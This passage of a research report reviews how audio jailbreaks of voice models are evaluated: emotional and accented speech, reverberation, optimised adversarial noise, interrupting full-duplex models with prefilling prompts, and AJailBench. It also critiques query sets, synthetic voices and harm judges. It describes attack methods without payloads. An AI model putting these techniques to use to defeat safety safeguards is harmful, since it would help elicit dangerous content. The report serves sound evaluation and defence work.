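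An earlier experiment with a similar design produced a conflicting result, finding almost no effect of emotion on Qwen2-Audio. In *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025), which appeared at ICASSP 2026 as *Emotional Damage*, Feng, Liu and colleagues synthesised all 520 AdvBench requests in a neutral voice and in five emotions at three strengths each. They held the speaker constant, and at least three annotators had to agree on the emotion and strength of every emotional recording. Ten models received the recordings with a typed prompt to respond to the speech, and GPT-4o judged the answers. The table shows results for five of the ten models.

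| Model | Neutral | Emotion with lowest rate | Emotion with highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 1.54% | 1.15% (anger) | 2.76% (sadness) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.08% | 2.76% (anger) | 4.81% (disgust) |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 3.27% | 3.14% (sadness) | 8.01% (anger) |
| SALMONN-7B | 34.23% | 21.73% (fear) | 32.18% (happiness) |
| SALMONN-13B | 72.88% | 70.77% (anger) | 81.03% (disgust) |

The most effective emotion differed between models, and on SALMONN-7B every emotion did worse than the neutral voice. The paper concludes that most models were most vulnerable at medium emotional strength, but its figures show this for only five of the ten. MiniCPM-o, for example, went from 3.65% for medium anger to 16.92% for strong anger.

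Angry speech jailbroke Qwen2-Audio 1.15% of the time in one study and 36.8% in the other. Both studies held the words and the speaker fixed, and their success rates for neutral speech were fairly close (1.54% and 4.2%), so a stricter judge or harder requests probably don't explain the whole gap. The studies used different text-to-speech software, and only Feng, Liu and colleagues added a typed prompt. Either difference could have a large effect, but nobody has tested them. Qian and Li withheld their recordings and code to prevent misuse, which makes the discrepancy harder to resolve. For now, it would be unwise to quote either number as the effect of anger on Qwen2-Audio.

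**Styles that also change the words.** *StyleBreak* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the AAAI 2026 conference, varied emotion, age and gender. In the tests that kept the original words, an emotional voice raised success rates on four open models by 9.1% on average. Elderly voices succeeded more often than children's, and male voices more often than female ones. Each style drew on several reference clips, so the speaker could change along with the emotion.

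In the full attack, a language model first rewords the request to sound emotional, and a small trained network then picks an emotion, age and gender for each request. The paper's headline gains of 7.1% to 22.3% come from this combination, with three attempts per request. A breakdown of the attack shows how much each part contributes.

| Input | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | MERaLiON | Ultravox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
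| Original words, typed | 1.1% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Emotional rewording, typed | 8.9% | 4.1% | 12.1% | 9.6% |
| Original words, spoken | 10.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Emotional rewording, spoken | 15.3% | 7.0% | 20.5% | 5.4% |
| Rewording and random voice style | 17.2% | 9.6% | 35.1% | 14.8% |
| Rewording and chosen style | 30.5% | 22.2% | 37.8% | 16.9% |

Adding a random voice style to the reworded request raised the success rate by about 2 percentage points on Qwen2-Audio, 3 on Qwen2.5-Omni, 9 on Ultravox and 15 on MERaLiON. On the two Qwen models, most of the remaining gain comes from choosing the style. Since the chosen emotion determines the wording as well as the voice, that gain can't be attributed to sound. Li and colleagues also tried styles selected for Qwen2-Audio on GPT-4o, where the success rate rose by 2.1% to 9.5% depending on the underlying attack.

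Delivery also affects how often models refuse harmless requests. *AOR-Bench* (2026) measures refusals of requests that sound alarming but are safe to answer. With the words and background held fixed, Qwen3-Omni refused 49.8% of them in a male voice and 41.8% in a female voice. Gemini 2.5's refusal rate varied little with emotion, from 65.8% to 68.5%. If a voice lowers refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, the model has become less cautious in general. A test that uses only harmful requests can't distinguish this from a specific weakness.

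### Accent and language

An accent changes only how a prompt sounds, while translation also changes its words, and a model's safety training may cover some languages better than others. A higher success rate in German than in English is therefore weak evidence that sound affects whether a jailbreak succeeds.

In *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2025) tested both on five open models in April 2025. They translated the AdvBench requests into five languages and gave the models each version as text and as synthetic speech. They used Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers.

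Jailbreak attempts succeeded 2.02% of the time in spoken English and 12.31% in spoken German. When the same requests were typed, the rates were 2.38% in English and 3.92% in German, so translation alone adds about 1.5 percentage points. The remaining 8.75 points appear only when the requests are spoken, which points to the audio channel. However, poor recognition of German speech could explain them as easily as a gap in safety training.

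According to the paper's abstract, the success rate of multilingual audio was 3.1 times that of text, but that ratio is for German. Averaged over all six languages, the rates were 6.23% for speech and 3.86% for text, a ratio of 1.6.

The researchers tested accents using two kinds of synthetic voice reading English. Jailbreaks succeeded 2.54% of the time on average with voices built from accented English, such as Kenyan or Australian, which the paper calls natural accents. That is barely more than with the American voice. The average was 11.42% with voices built for another language, such as Japanese or Arabic, which the paper calls synthetic accents. A Japanese voice model reading English may produce sounds that few Japanese speakers of English would make, so the natural accents are the better guide to how real accents affect a model.

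OpenAI also found little effect of accent when it tested GPT-4o in 2024. It compared the product's own voices with 27 English voice samples from speakers in many countries and found no overall difference in when the model complied or refused. The comparison used an internal set of conversations instead of jailbreaks.

### Reverberation, noise and speed

Accent mattered more once Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr degraded the recordings. They kept the words and voice the same but added echo, a whisper-like filter and three kinds of reverberation, including ordinary room reverberation and the resonance of an electric guitar. With the guitar resonance, the average success rate rose from 2.02% to 17.62% for American English and from 2.54% to 35.39% for the natural accents.

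An accent might therefore weaken refusals only when the recording is also poor. The evidence is weak, because the two groups don't cover the same requests. The accent results are mostly multiples of 0.25 percentage points, which implies 400 recordings per accent, compared with 520 for American English.

The abstract highlights a rise in success rate of 57.25 percentage points, from 4.00% to 61.25%, for a Kenyan accent with room reverberation on the model MERaLiON. Almost all of that increase comes from the reverberation, since the other five accents reached between 52.25% and 58.75% on the same model with the same reverberation. Reverberation also makes speech harder to recognise, so it may obscure the words that would normally trigger a refusal. Testing a cascaded system built on the same recogniser would have helped to show whether it does.

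Changing the speed of speech is simpler, but its effects are no more consistent. Fast speech succeeded on 32 of 95 requests in Qian and Li's experiment, compared with four at normal speed. On the harmless requests in *AOR-Bench*, faster speech made Gemini 2.5 refuse more often and MiMo-V2-Omni less often. Some attacks exploit this unpredictability by submitting thousands of random variations of a recording until one works.

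There is little evidence on how background noise affects jailbreaks of commercial products. OpenAI reported in August 2024 that poor audio quality, background noise and echoes seemed to weaken GPT-4o's safeguards, but it called the evidence anecdotal and gave no rates. In the same report, it warned that tests built with text-to-speech may miss the effects of intonation, noise and people talking over one another.

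### Optimised disturbances

Noise can also be designed to defeat a particular model. The attacker picks a target reply, usually the opening of a compliant answer, and calculates how each point in the waveform should change to make that reply more likely. This calculation requires white-box access to the model. The attacker then alters the recording slightly, keeping the change within a set limit so that listeners hardly notice it, and repeats the process. The words and the voice stay the same.

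Unoptimised noise is the important control for this kind of attack. Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025) included it in *SPIRIT*, where they attacked two open models, Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni, using 246 harmful questions in three synthetic voices.

| Input | Qwen2-Audio | LLaMA-Omni |
|---|---|---|
| Clean speech | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Speech with random noise | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Speech with optimised noise | 79.47% | 91.69% |

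Adding random noise alone did nothing here, so the success comes from the optimisation. However, Djanibekov and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the model produced the target reply, which was only an affirmation, so a harmful answer without that opening could still count as a failure. Other studies recorded some harmful answers from Qwen2-Audio on clean speech, including four of 95 in Qian and Li's neutral condition. The random-noise result is a good control for the optimised attack, but it doesn't prove that ordinary noise is safe.

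The last two figures also don't predict how well the attack would work on a hosted model. The attacker calculates the disturbance to fit one model's parameters, and a different model may respond to it as if it were random noise. An attacker can't repeat that calculation on a hosted service, and has to either hope that a disturbance made on an open model carries over or search by trial and error. The service may also compress the audio, which can destroy a finely tuned signal, and may check the answer before the user hears it. The 91.69% rate on LLaMA-Omni shows what is possible with full access to that model, so the rate for a hosted model has to be measured by testing the hosted model itself.

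### Interrupting a model while it speaks

Timing can vary while the words and the voice stay fixed. In 2024, OpenAI noted anecdotally that interrupting GPT-4o, on purpose or by accident, seemed to weaken its safeguards. *DuplexJail* (Roh, Chandran and colleagues, September 2026) measured the effect on four open full-duplex models.

A neutral synthetic voice read a harmful request from AdvBench or HarmBench, then a short follow-up prompt. The follow-up prompts adapt a text technique called response prefilling, which supplies the beginning of a compliant answer for the model to continue. The researchers used the same three prompts for every request and varied only their timing. In one version, the follow-up prompt interrupted the model after a refusal phrase appeared in its text output.

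The most important controls deliver the same prompt at other times, either as the request ends or after the model has finished answering. They separate the effect of the interruption from the effect of saying something extra. The table gives success rates for the strongest of the three prompts, averaged over three runs.

| Model and query set | No prompt | As request ends | 0.5 s later | 1.0 s later | After the answer |
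|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex, AdvBench | 6.5% | 29.3% | 38.2% | 40.3% | 31.2% |
| PersonaPlex, HarmBench | 11.0% | 19.5% | 25.7% | 20.5% | 23.7% |
| PersonaPlex-RL, AdvBench | 9.4% | 39.9% | 46.2% | 48.7% | 37.9% |
| PersonaPlex-RL, HarmBench | 14.7% | 30.2% | 27.0% | 24.8% | 28.3% |
| FLM-Audio, AdvBench | 19.3% | 15.1% | 13.3% | 18.6% | 20.2% |
| BayLing-Duplex, AdvBench | 41.2% | 34.2% | 21.6% | 15.3% | 40.3% |

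On PersonaPlex and AdvBench, the prompt raises the success rate by up to 33.8 percentage points, from 6.5% to 40.3%. Saying it after the model's answer raises the rate by 24.7 points, and interrupting the answer with it adds about nine more. An evaluator who reported only the 6.5% and 40.3% rates would attribute the whole increase to the interruption, although most of it comes from the words.

Even those nine points may be an overestimate, because the researchers chose their prompts by trying them on PersonaPlex with AdvBench requests. HarmBench is the fairer test because they didn't use it to choose the prompts. On HarmBench, the better of the two delays beats speaking after the answer by only two points on PersonaPlex, less than the variation between runs. On PersonaPlex-RL, both delays do worse than speaking as the request ends or after the answer.

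Waiting for a refusal before interrupting made little difference to success rates on AdvBench, which were 35.6% for PersonaPlex and 48.6% for PersonaPlex-RL. The judge scored each response as a whole, so these rates don't show how often a model began to refuse and then gave in.

BayLing-Duplex's measured harmfulness fell from 41.2% to 15.3% when it was interrupted at the longer delay. Roh, Chandran and colleagues caution that the interruption may simply have cut its answers short, and they didn't test whether it also shortened answers to harmless questions.

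On FLM-Audio, a second prompt delivered half a second after the request raised the attack success rate from 19.3% to 29.6% on AdvBench and from 6.5% to 20.2% on HarmBench. But in recordings without any interruption, the model had started speaking by that point in only about 5% of trials. FLM-Audio's largest increase therefore came from a prompt that usually arrived before the model began speaking, and the model may have processed that prompt as the end of the request.

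## Choosing harmful requests and turning them into speech

Nearly all the experiments described so far began with a harmful query set, a fixed list of written requests that a model should refuse. The researchers then turned the list into speech, usually with software. Both steps affect the success rate, whatever the attack.

### The written query sets

At least six of those experiments took requests from AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests published with a text attack in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). Its creators wrote 50 requests by hand and had a language model without safety training generate more, showing it five examples at a time. This method tends to produce near-duplicates. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) counts 24 AdvBench requests that mention a bomb. A model that answers one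 of them will probably answer several, so the set provides less evidence than 520 distinct requests would.

A reduced version of AdvBench removes much of the repetition, but *HarmLevelBench* (2024) criticises it for having almost a single request per topic, so the result for a topic depends on one wording. A paper that says only "AdvBench" could mean either version.

Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) compiled *JailbreakBench*, a set of 100 distinct harmful requests in ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies. They note that many earlier sets contain duplicates or requests that nobody could fulfil, and they kept only requests that a model could carry out in text. They took 18 requests from AdvBench and 27 from HarmBench and a related competition, and wrote the other 55. Because of this overlap, similar results on AdvBench and JailbreakBench are not fully independent. A set's name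 may also not be enough to identify the requests tested, since Yu and colleagues reported results on 300 JailbreakBench requests, three times the number of harmful requests in the published set.

*HarmBench* (2024) puts more emphasis on whether an answer would add to what an attacker can already find. One of its creators searched Google for 20 random requests from each of several sets and found answers to 50% of the AdvBench requests but none of HarmBench's contextual requests, which come with detailed background. By contrast, *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) deliberately uses questions that a non-expert with Google could answer fully in under an hour. Success on searchable requests shows that a model's refusals failed, but gives little evidence of how much danger the answers add.

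HarmBench's contextual requests are awkward to speak because the background text included with each one makes the recording long, and a voice app may start answering before the recording ends. Other HarmBench requests depend on an image, so they can't be made in speech alone. A spoken test that uses HarmBench should therefore state which parts it uses.

The FigStep questions, also known as SafeBench, come from research on jailbreaking models that accept images. There are 500 questions, 50 on each of ten topics, according to *Jailbreak Large Vision-Language Models Through Multi-Modal Linkage* (2024). Seven topics concern misuse, such as fraud and malware, and the other three are legal opinion, financial advice and health consultation. *Jailbreak-AudioBench* (2025) includes some of the questions in its spoken set, alongside requests from AdvBench and two other collections.

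FigStep's three advice topics are a problem for a jailbreak test because a model can answer them responsibly. *Two Birds, One Projection* (2026) describes all ten FigStep topics as prohibited by OpenAI's and Meta's policies. But for similar professional questions in MM-SafetyBench, it says a model should add a suitable disclaimer rather than refuse. If a judge counted every answer as harmful, an attack would have a 30% success rate against a model that refused all the misuse questions and answered all the advice questions responsibly. Yang, Qu and colleagues used 350 questions in seven categories, which matches the size of FigStep without its advice topics.

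### Requests that no policy forbids

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in a set of 160 text prompts that Chu and colleagues had written for a large comparison of jailbreaks. The set has ten prompts for each of 16 categories drawn from the usage policies of major providers. Even without a jailbreak, between 31% and 52% of the prompts succeeded, depending on the model. In categories such as adult content, the rate reached 80% to 94%. Some of those prompts were ordinary questions, such as how subscriptions to adult websites work.

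The audit checked the ten "political activities" prompts against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force during the original study. Complying with one prompt would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline, and two were harmless. Chu and colleagues had reported a success rate above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented it as a failure to enforce an explicit prohibition. The rate can't support that conclusion, because only one of the ten prompts clearly asked for something prohibited. In the example answers Chu and colleagues published, Llama 3 refused that prompt.

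Many of the doubtful prompts began with "can you", which may be a question about the model's abilities rather than a request to act. A reply of "yes" or a request for more details doesn't yet contain anything the policy forbids. The same problem can arise when an evaluator rewrites typed commands to sound natural in speech, since people often phrase spoken requests as questions.

The effect on a success rate is easy to calculate. Suppose a share *h* of the set is harmless, and the judge counts every answer to those requests as a success. If the success rate on the forbidden requests is *r*, then

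measured rate = *h* + (1 − *h*) × *r*

With *h* = 0.2, attacks that succeed on 10% and 40% of the forbidden requests would appear to succeed on 28% and 52%. The second attack is four times as successful as the first, but its measured rate is less than twice as high. If the model refuses every forbidden request when there is no attack, the baseline is 20%. Subtracting it leaves 8% and 32%, much closer to the true rates.

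Comparing success rates across categories is even harder. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that one category may contain easier prompts than another, so a higher rate for fraud than for malware doesn't necessarily mean that the model is more likely to help with fraud in general. The comparison would be more meaningful if the prompts in each category reflected what users actually ask.

Some researchers filter a set of requests before using it. *Jailbreak Large Vision-Language Models Through Multi-Modal Linkage* used GPT-4o mini to score the MM-SafetyBench questions from 1 to 4 by how seriously they violated a usage policy, and kept only those that scored 4. This is quick, but it relies on one model's interpretation of the policy. A person should at least read the requests that several models answer without an attack, because these are the most likely to be harmless.

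An evaluation also needs to give the date of the policy it uses, because a request that the policy prohibited when the set was written may be acceptable by the time of the test. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* maps its categories to the terms of five providers and notes that OpenAI revised its policy in January 2024.

### Choosing the voice

Researchers usually use text-to-speech because it is cheap and can repeat the same words in the same way. *JALMBench* (2025), for instance, used Google's software at its default settings. Feng and colleagues used Qwen3-TTS for their JailbreakBench recordings, and they warn that synthetic speech may not represent spontaneous talk, natural accents, microphones or noisy surroundings. They treat their success rates as evidence of weaknesses under controlled conditions, not as estimates of how often attacks succeed in real use.

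The choice of text-to-speech software may matter a great deal, because it is one of the few known differences between the two studies with conflicting results for angry speech on Qwen2-Audio. Evaluators should record the product, version, voice and settings, and keep the audio files, since a hosted service can change its voices without notice.

Text-to-speech software may also alter the words by skipping symbols, expanding abbreviations or spelling out words it doesn't recognise. Spelling a harmful word aloud is a jailbreak technique, so an evaluator could test it by accident. Someone should listen to the recordings, or at least those with unusual words, and correct the script before the test begins.

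Using a single voice for every request keeps the comparison clean, but the results may not hold for other speakers. In *AOR-Bench*, changing only the speaker's gender changed how often a model refused. Giving each request a different voice broadens the test, but then the evaluator can't tell whether an attack succeeded because of the voice or the request. Producing every request in each of a few voices avoids both problems.

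Human speakers have natural accents and hesitations that speech software may not reproduce. But they vary from one take to the next, and people reading a script don't sound like people making their own requests. If humans record the attack, they should record the neutral version too, a control missing from Qian and Li's study.

Translation can also introduce error by softening a request or making it more explicit, so a bilingual reader should compare the versions. The model should receive the translated text as well as the recording, to separate the effect of translation from that of speech. The voice should also suit the language, because a voice built for a different language may not resemble any real group of speakers.

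### Intelligibility, microphones and rooms

Unclear speech can raise or lower the measured success rate, depending on the judge. A model that mishears a harmful request may answer a different, harmless one. A judge that examines the content of the answer will count this as a failed attack, but one that only looks for refusal phrases will count it as a success.

When evaluators compare a speech recogniser's transcript with the script, they should give extra weight to the words that make the request harmful, because a transcript can match 95% of a long prompt and still miss one of them. Human listeners should also check a sample of the audio, because a recogniser can fail on speech that people understand, or fill in a missing word from context.

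When a recording fails the check, the evaluator should drop that request from every condition, as Qian and Li did. Dropping only the unclear attack recordings would mean testing the attack and its control on different requests.

Sending an audio file directly to the model avoids the effects of the microphone and room, so it is a good way to isolate the effect of changing the voice. But users of a phone app speak into a microphone, and the app may then suppress noise, compress the sound or try to detect when the speaker has finished. Playback through the air lowered success rates in one earlier experiment, and simulated reverberation raised them in another, so the success rate in real use may be higher or lower than the rate measured with clean files. A test of a finished product should therefore include some recordings played aloud into its microphone.

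### AJailBench as a worked case

*Audio Jailbreak* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced AJailBench, a set of 1,495 spoken prompts in ten categories. The paper appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026, but the figures below come from the May 2025 version.

AJailBench is built from written jailbreaks, some collected from research papers and online forums and others generated with existing tools. It includes only prompts that had already got past the safeguards of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. This makes the set harder for models to resist, but success rates on it don't measure how often a model answers a plain harmful request. A language model assigned each prompt to a category from OpenAI's policies. The category identifies the prompt's topic, but not whether answering it would break the policy.

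When any answer without a refusal phrase counts as a success, SALMONN's overall success rate is 13.7%, but the simple average of its ten category rates is about 21%. The categories must therefore also differ in size, and the overall rate depends on how many prompts of each kind the researchers collected.

Google's text-to-speech software read the prompts in 118 voices with British, American, Australian and Indian accents. Using many voices limits the influence of any one of them, but each voice read only about 13 prompts, so the set can't be used to measure how much the voice matters. Having every voice read every prompt would have required more than 176,000 recordings. The software also spelled out the garbled words that appear in some of the generated jailbreaks.

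Song and colleagues then made a second version of the set, AJailBench-APT+, by altering the recordings. They changed properties such as pitch, speed and volume, or added background noise, and used a search procedure to choose the combination for each prompt. The search looked for alterations that made the model's answer as unlike a standard refusal as possible. An irrelevant answer meets that goal as well as a harmful one, so without a check that the speech kept its meaning, the search could succeed by making the speech unintelligible.

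To prevent this, they required the transcript of an altered recording to stay similar to that of the original. If *x* is the original recording, *x*′ the altered one and *S* the similarity of their transcripts, an alteration was allowed only if

*S*(*x*, *x*′) ≥ 0.638

The threshold came from a listening test. Three students rated the intelligibility of 150 recordings, which had undergone up to 15 rounds of random alterations, from 0 to 10. After 13 rounds, most recordings scored below 4, which the researchers took to mean they were hard to understand. They then applied 13 rounds to the whole set, and the average similarity between the original and altered transcripts was 0.638.

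That threshold is too lenient. It is the average score of recordings that had already become hard to understand, so perhaps half of them would pass. As further protection, the researchers limited the search to ten rounds and checked by hand that the altered recordings were intelligible. A threshold at which listeners could still follow the request easily would have been safer.

The results suggest that some meaning was lost anyway. The first three columns show the share of answers without a refusal phrase, and the last two show the share that GPT-4o judged to violate policy. The rates for the same clean recordings differ between the main results and the alteration test.

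| Model | No refusal phrase, clean (main results) | No refusal phrase, clean (alteration test) | No refusal phrase, altered | Policy violation, clean | Policy violation, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN | 13.7% | 35.6% | 43.3% | 57.7% | 47.1% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 55.2% | 49.1% | 52.6% | 66.4% | 53.7% |
| DiVA | 75.2% | 58.0% | 67.4% | 58.0% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 54.8% | 61.1% | 73.7% | 77.3% | 75.3% |
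| GPT-4o | 19.0% | 23.5% | 31.4% | 35.0% | 24.9% |

In the alteration test, all five models used refusal phrases less often when the audio was altered. Song and colleagues conclude that small changes that preserve meaning can significantly weaken a model's safety. But policy violations fell for every model, by 2 to 13 percentage points, and so did the relevance of the answers to the prompts. Both declines would be expected if the models had partly misheard the requests. The average harmfulness score did rise for four of the five models, but by no more than 0.35 on a five-point scale.

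The conclusion is weaker still because the paper's two sets of clean results differ. For Qwen2-Audio and DiVA, the altered recordings drew fewer answers without a refusal phrase than the clean recordings did in the main results. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, and the policy-violation rates for clean audio are the same in both sets. Publishing the number of recordings behind each figure would have helped readers work out what had changed.

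### The matched harmless set

Attacks have a success rate of zero against a model that refuses every request or can't understand speech. Including harmless requests in the test exposes both problems. Song and colleagues remark that SALMONN often failed to help with harmless requests, but none of their five measures is a refusal rate for harmless requests, so readers can't tell how much of the model's apparent safety comes from this failure.

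The harmless requests should cover the same topics as the harmful ones. JailbreakBench pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on the same subject, so a request to plan a crime might be paired with a question about past cases. A model that reacts only to alarming words will refuse both. Chao and colleagues acknowledge that some of their harmless requests are borderline and that providers may disagree about them. Refusing some of them therefore isn't always a fault, and changes in the refusal rate are easier to interpret than its level.

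Feng and colleagues gave ten open models spoken versions of the harmful and harmless requests in JailbreakBench. With no attack and no added defence, the models complied with 7.1% of the harmful requests and refused 17.1% of the harmless ones. A defensive prompt reduced compliance with harmful requests to 0.3% but raised refusals of harmless ones to 46.1%.

They measured refusals of harmless requests only on recordings without an attack. A test of how sound affects a model should give harmless requests the same voices, emotions and distortions as harmful ones, to separate a general loss of caution from a specific weakness.

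Altered harmless recordings can also show whether the model still understands the speech. A speech recogniser's transcript doesn't show what the model understood, and the model may refuse to repeat a harmful request. It is less likely to refuse a harmless one, so an irrelevant answer suggests that the distortion obscured the words. If AJailBench had included such recordings, they could have helped to explain why its altered prompts led to both fewer refusals and fewer policy violations.

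### What to publish

An evaluator can publish the following record without releasing a working attack, so teams that withhold their recordings to prevent misuse, as Qian and Li did, should still publish the record.

| Part of the test | What to record |
|---|---|
| Requests | Name and version of each source set, identifiers of the requests used, number in each category, duplicates removed |
| Policy | The policy and its date, who checked the requests against it, how many were clear violations, borderline or harmless |
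| Script | Changes made for speech, method of translation, any typed text sent with the audio |
| Voice | Software, version and settings, or number of human speakers and their instructions; accents, and how voices were assigned to requests |
| Audio path | Direct file or playback, file format and compression, microphone, distance and room |
| Intelligibility | Recogniser and listeners used, the threshold and the reason for it, recordings rejected in each condition |
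| Harmless requests | Source and method of matching, whether they received the same voices and alterations, benign refusal rate in each condition |

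## Deciding whether a response is harmful

Two teams that play the same recordings to the same model can report very different success rates if they use different judges, the people or programs that decide whether each response is harmful.

### The judges in use

The cheapest method, refusal-phrase matching, searches the response for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't help" and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compared this method with GPT-4 on 100 text responses, using the majority vote of three people as the correct label. Both methods missed 13.2% of the harmful responses, but phrase matching wrongly flagged 53.2% of the harmless ones as harmful, against 4.8% for GPT-4. These percentages imply 38 harmful and 62 harmless responses, so the attack success rate would be 66% by phrase matching,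 36% by GPT-4 and 38% by the human labels.

Safety classifiers are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard checks a conversation against a list of hazard categories, while the HarmBench classifier decides whether the response carries out the requested behaviour. Both are free to download and don't change unless the evaluator changes them, which makes results easy to repeat. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares candidate judges for JailbreakBench with human labels. The first Llama Guard agreed with the labels on 72.0% of responses, the HarmBench classifier on 78.3% and Llama Guard 2 on 87.7%. The general-purpose models GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B both exceeded 90%. JailbreakBench uses Llama-3-70B because OpenAI can change GPT-4 at any time.

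A general-purpose model used as a judge needs a rubric, written instructions that define what counts as harmful. In their comparison of ten voice models, Feng and colleagues gave the judge the request and the response as text and asked for a single digit. Under their rubric, the judge must accept the dataset's label for the request and consider only whether the response provides the harmful content.

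Naming a judge may not be enough to identify it. StrongReject, for instance, is available both as a rubric for a language model and as a separately trained scorer, and the two can disagree. The underlying model also matters, so *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) ran five of the six judges it compared on the same model. An evaluator should publish the judge's model and version, the full rubric, and the score at which a response counts as harmful.

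Researchers usually test automated judges against labels from human annotators. Human annotation is slow and expensive, and annotators need a rubric as much as a language model does.

### Partial, mistaken and irrelevant answers

Most judges correctly classify a flat refusal or a complete set of instructions. They differ on the responses in between, partly because they make mistakes and partly because they apply different definitions of "harmful".

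*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated judges, used a five-level scale for its human labels. Level 1 is an explicit refusal, level 2 is a response that seems to engage but avoids complying, and level 3 gives some relevant information with heavy caveats or incomplete instructions. The audit counts level 3 and above as harmful, whereas Feng and colleagues' rubric counts vague or high-level information as safe. The table shows how four judges would treat difficult cases if they followed their own rules perfectly.

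| Response | Refusal-phrase matching | Llama Guard | Feng and colleagues' rubric | Human scale in *A Coin Flip for Safety* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some relevant information with heavy caveats | Harmful, unless a caveat contains a listed phrase | Depends on whether the information falls in a hazard category | Harmful only if the information is concrete | Harmful |
| Sensible answer to a misheard, harmless question | Harmful | Not harmful | Not harmful | Not harmful |
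| Irrelevant or garbled answer | Harmful | Not harmful | Not harmful | Not harmful |
| Willing answer with instructions that would fail | Harmful | Harmful if the topic is | Harmful if the instructions are concrete | Harmful |

Suppose a model gives complete instructions for 10% of requests and vague hints for another 15%. The success rate is 10% or 25%, depending on whether partial answers count as successes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* counts them. An evaluator can avoid the choice by reporting partial and full compliance separately.

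Phrase matching is especially unreliable for voice models because it counts even a harmless answer to a misheard question as a success. Responses are harder to classify when the model mishears one harmful request as another and answers it. Llama Guard may flag the answer because its content is harmful, while a judge that checks it against the original request may not. It's reasonable to record this as a separate kind of failure, since the model provided something harmful, but not what the attacker wanted.

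Some models, such as SALMONN, give so many irrelevant answers that phrase matching measures their incompetence as much as their safety. A judge needs the text of the request to recognise an irrelevant answer. For attacks that rewrite or translate the request, Feng and colleagues gave their judge the altered version. Including the original as well would help catch cases where the rewriting had lost the harmful part.

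The human labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its code wouldn't run. This is a sensible way to measure whether a model refuses, but it doesn't measure how much the answer would help an attacker. An expert would need to check the content for that. Most language-model judges can't do this reliably, and they may rate false instructions as useful if the tone is confident.

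### Judging a spoken answer

Many voice models produce text as well as speech, and most studies judge the text. For example, *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2026) passed each model's text output to the HarmBench classifier. If a product returns only sound, the evaluator has to transcribe the answer or use a judge that takes audio.

Ivry and Watanabe (2026) compared these options in *LALM-as-a-Judge*. (A LALM is a large audio-language model, which this report calls a voice model.) They started with 100 harmless synthetic conversations and made 24,000 unsafe versions, each with one turn replaced by an unsafe one. The replacements covered eight categories and five levels of severity. Each judge then scored the safety of a whole conversation from 0 to 1. The researchers defined sensitivity as the average drop in score from harmless to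 unsafe conversations, measured at the severity level where that drop was smallest.

| Judge | What it received | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (text only) | Exact script | 0.457 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (text only) | Transcript by Whisper Large | 0.282 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (text only) | Transcript by Whisper Base | 0.288 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | Audio and exact script | 0.280 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Audio and exact script | 0.231 |
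| MERaLiON | Audio only | 0.229 |

With an exact script, the text judge was clearly the most sensitive. It lost over a third of its sensitivity when given a Whisper Large transcript instead, although only 1.95% of the words in the unsafe turns were wrong. Ivry and Watanabe suggest that most of the evidence of harm is in a few words, so a small number of errors can remove it. Whisper Base made more than twice as many errors, but its transcripts did not reduce the judge's sensitivity any further, so the overall error rate is a poor guide to whether a transcript is good enough for judging.

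Even with transcription errors, the text judge was about as sensitive as the best audio judge, but this isn't a strong reason to prefer either. Changing the prompt alone shifted sensitivity by up to 0.4, and a second comparison in the paper reports a sensitivity of −0.114, instead of 0.231, for Qwen2-Audio with audio and script. The judges were also looking for one unsafe turn in a conversation. A jailbreak answer with several sentences of instructions contains more evidence, so transcription errors may affect the judgment less.

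Listening to the response seems most useful when delivery is part of the harm. Ivry and Watanabe measured how often the judges ranked severity levels in the right order. Adding audio to the transcript raised the score from about 0.54 to 0.71 for hate and from 0.61 to 0.76 for deception. When a request is for technical instructions, the words matter most, so a transcript checked against the recording should be enough. Short refusals need particular care, because a speech recogniser that writes "can" for "can't" turns a refusal into an offer to help.

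If the judge accepts audio, it should receive the response as audio but the request as text. Angry or distorted speech in the request might affect a judge built on a voice model the same way it affects the model under test.

A spoken answer may stop early because the attacker interrupts, the recording ends or a safeguard intervenes. If the model says "Sure, the first thing to do is" and then stops, it has shown willingness to comply but said nothing harmful. Phrase matching counts this as a successful attack, while a rubric that requires concrete content counts it as a failed one. A third label for these cases would show how often a model was about to comply, and would help to explain results such as BayLing-Duplex's apparent improvement when *DuplexJail* interrupted it.

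The text log can also be misleading, because a model may generate text faster than it speaks and the log may contain instructions that the user never heard. An evaluator of a finished product should judge the audio that was played, and keep the full text to show what the model would have said.

### How judge errors change the success rate

Let *a* be the true success rate. The judge catches a share TPR (the true positive rate) of the harmful responses and wrongly flags a share FPR (the false positive rate) of the harmless ones. The rate that an evaluator should expect to measure is then

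measured rate = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

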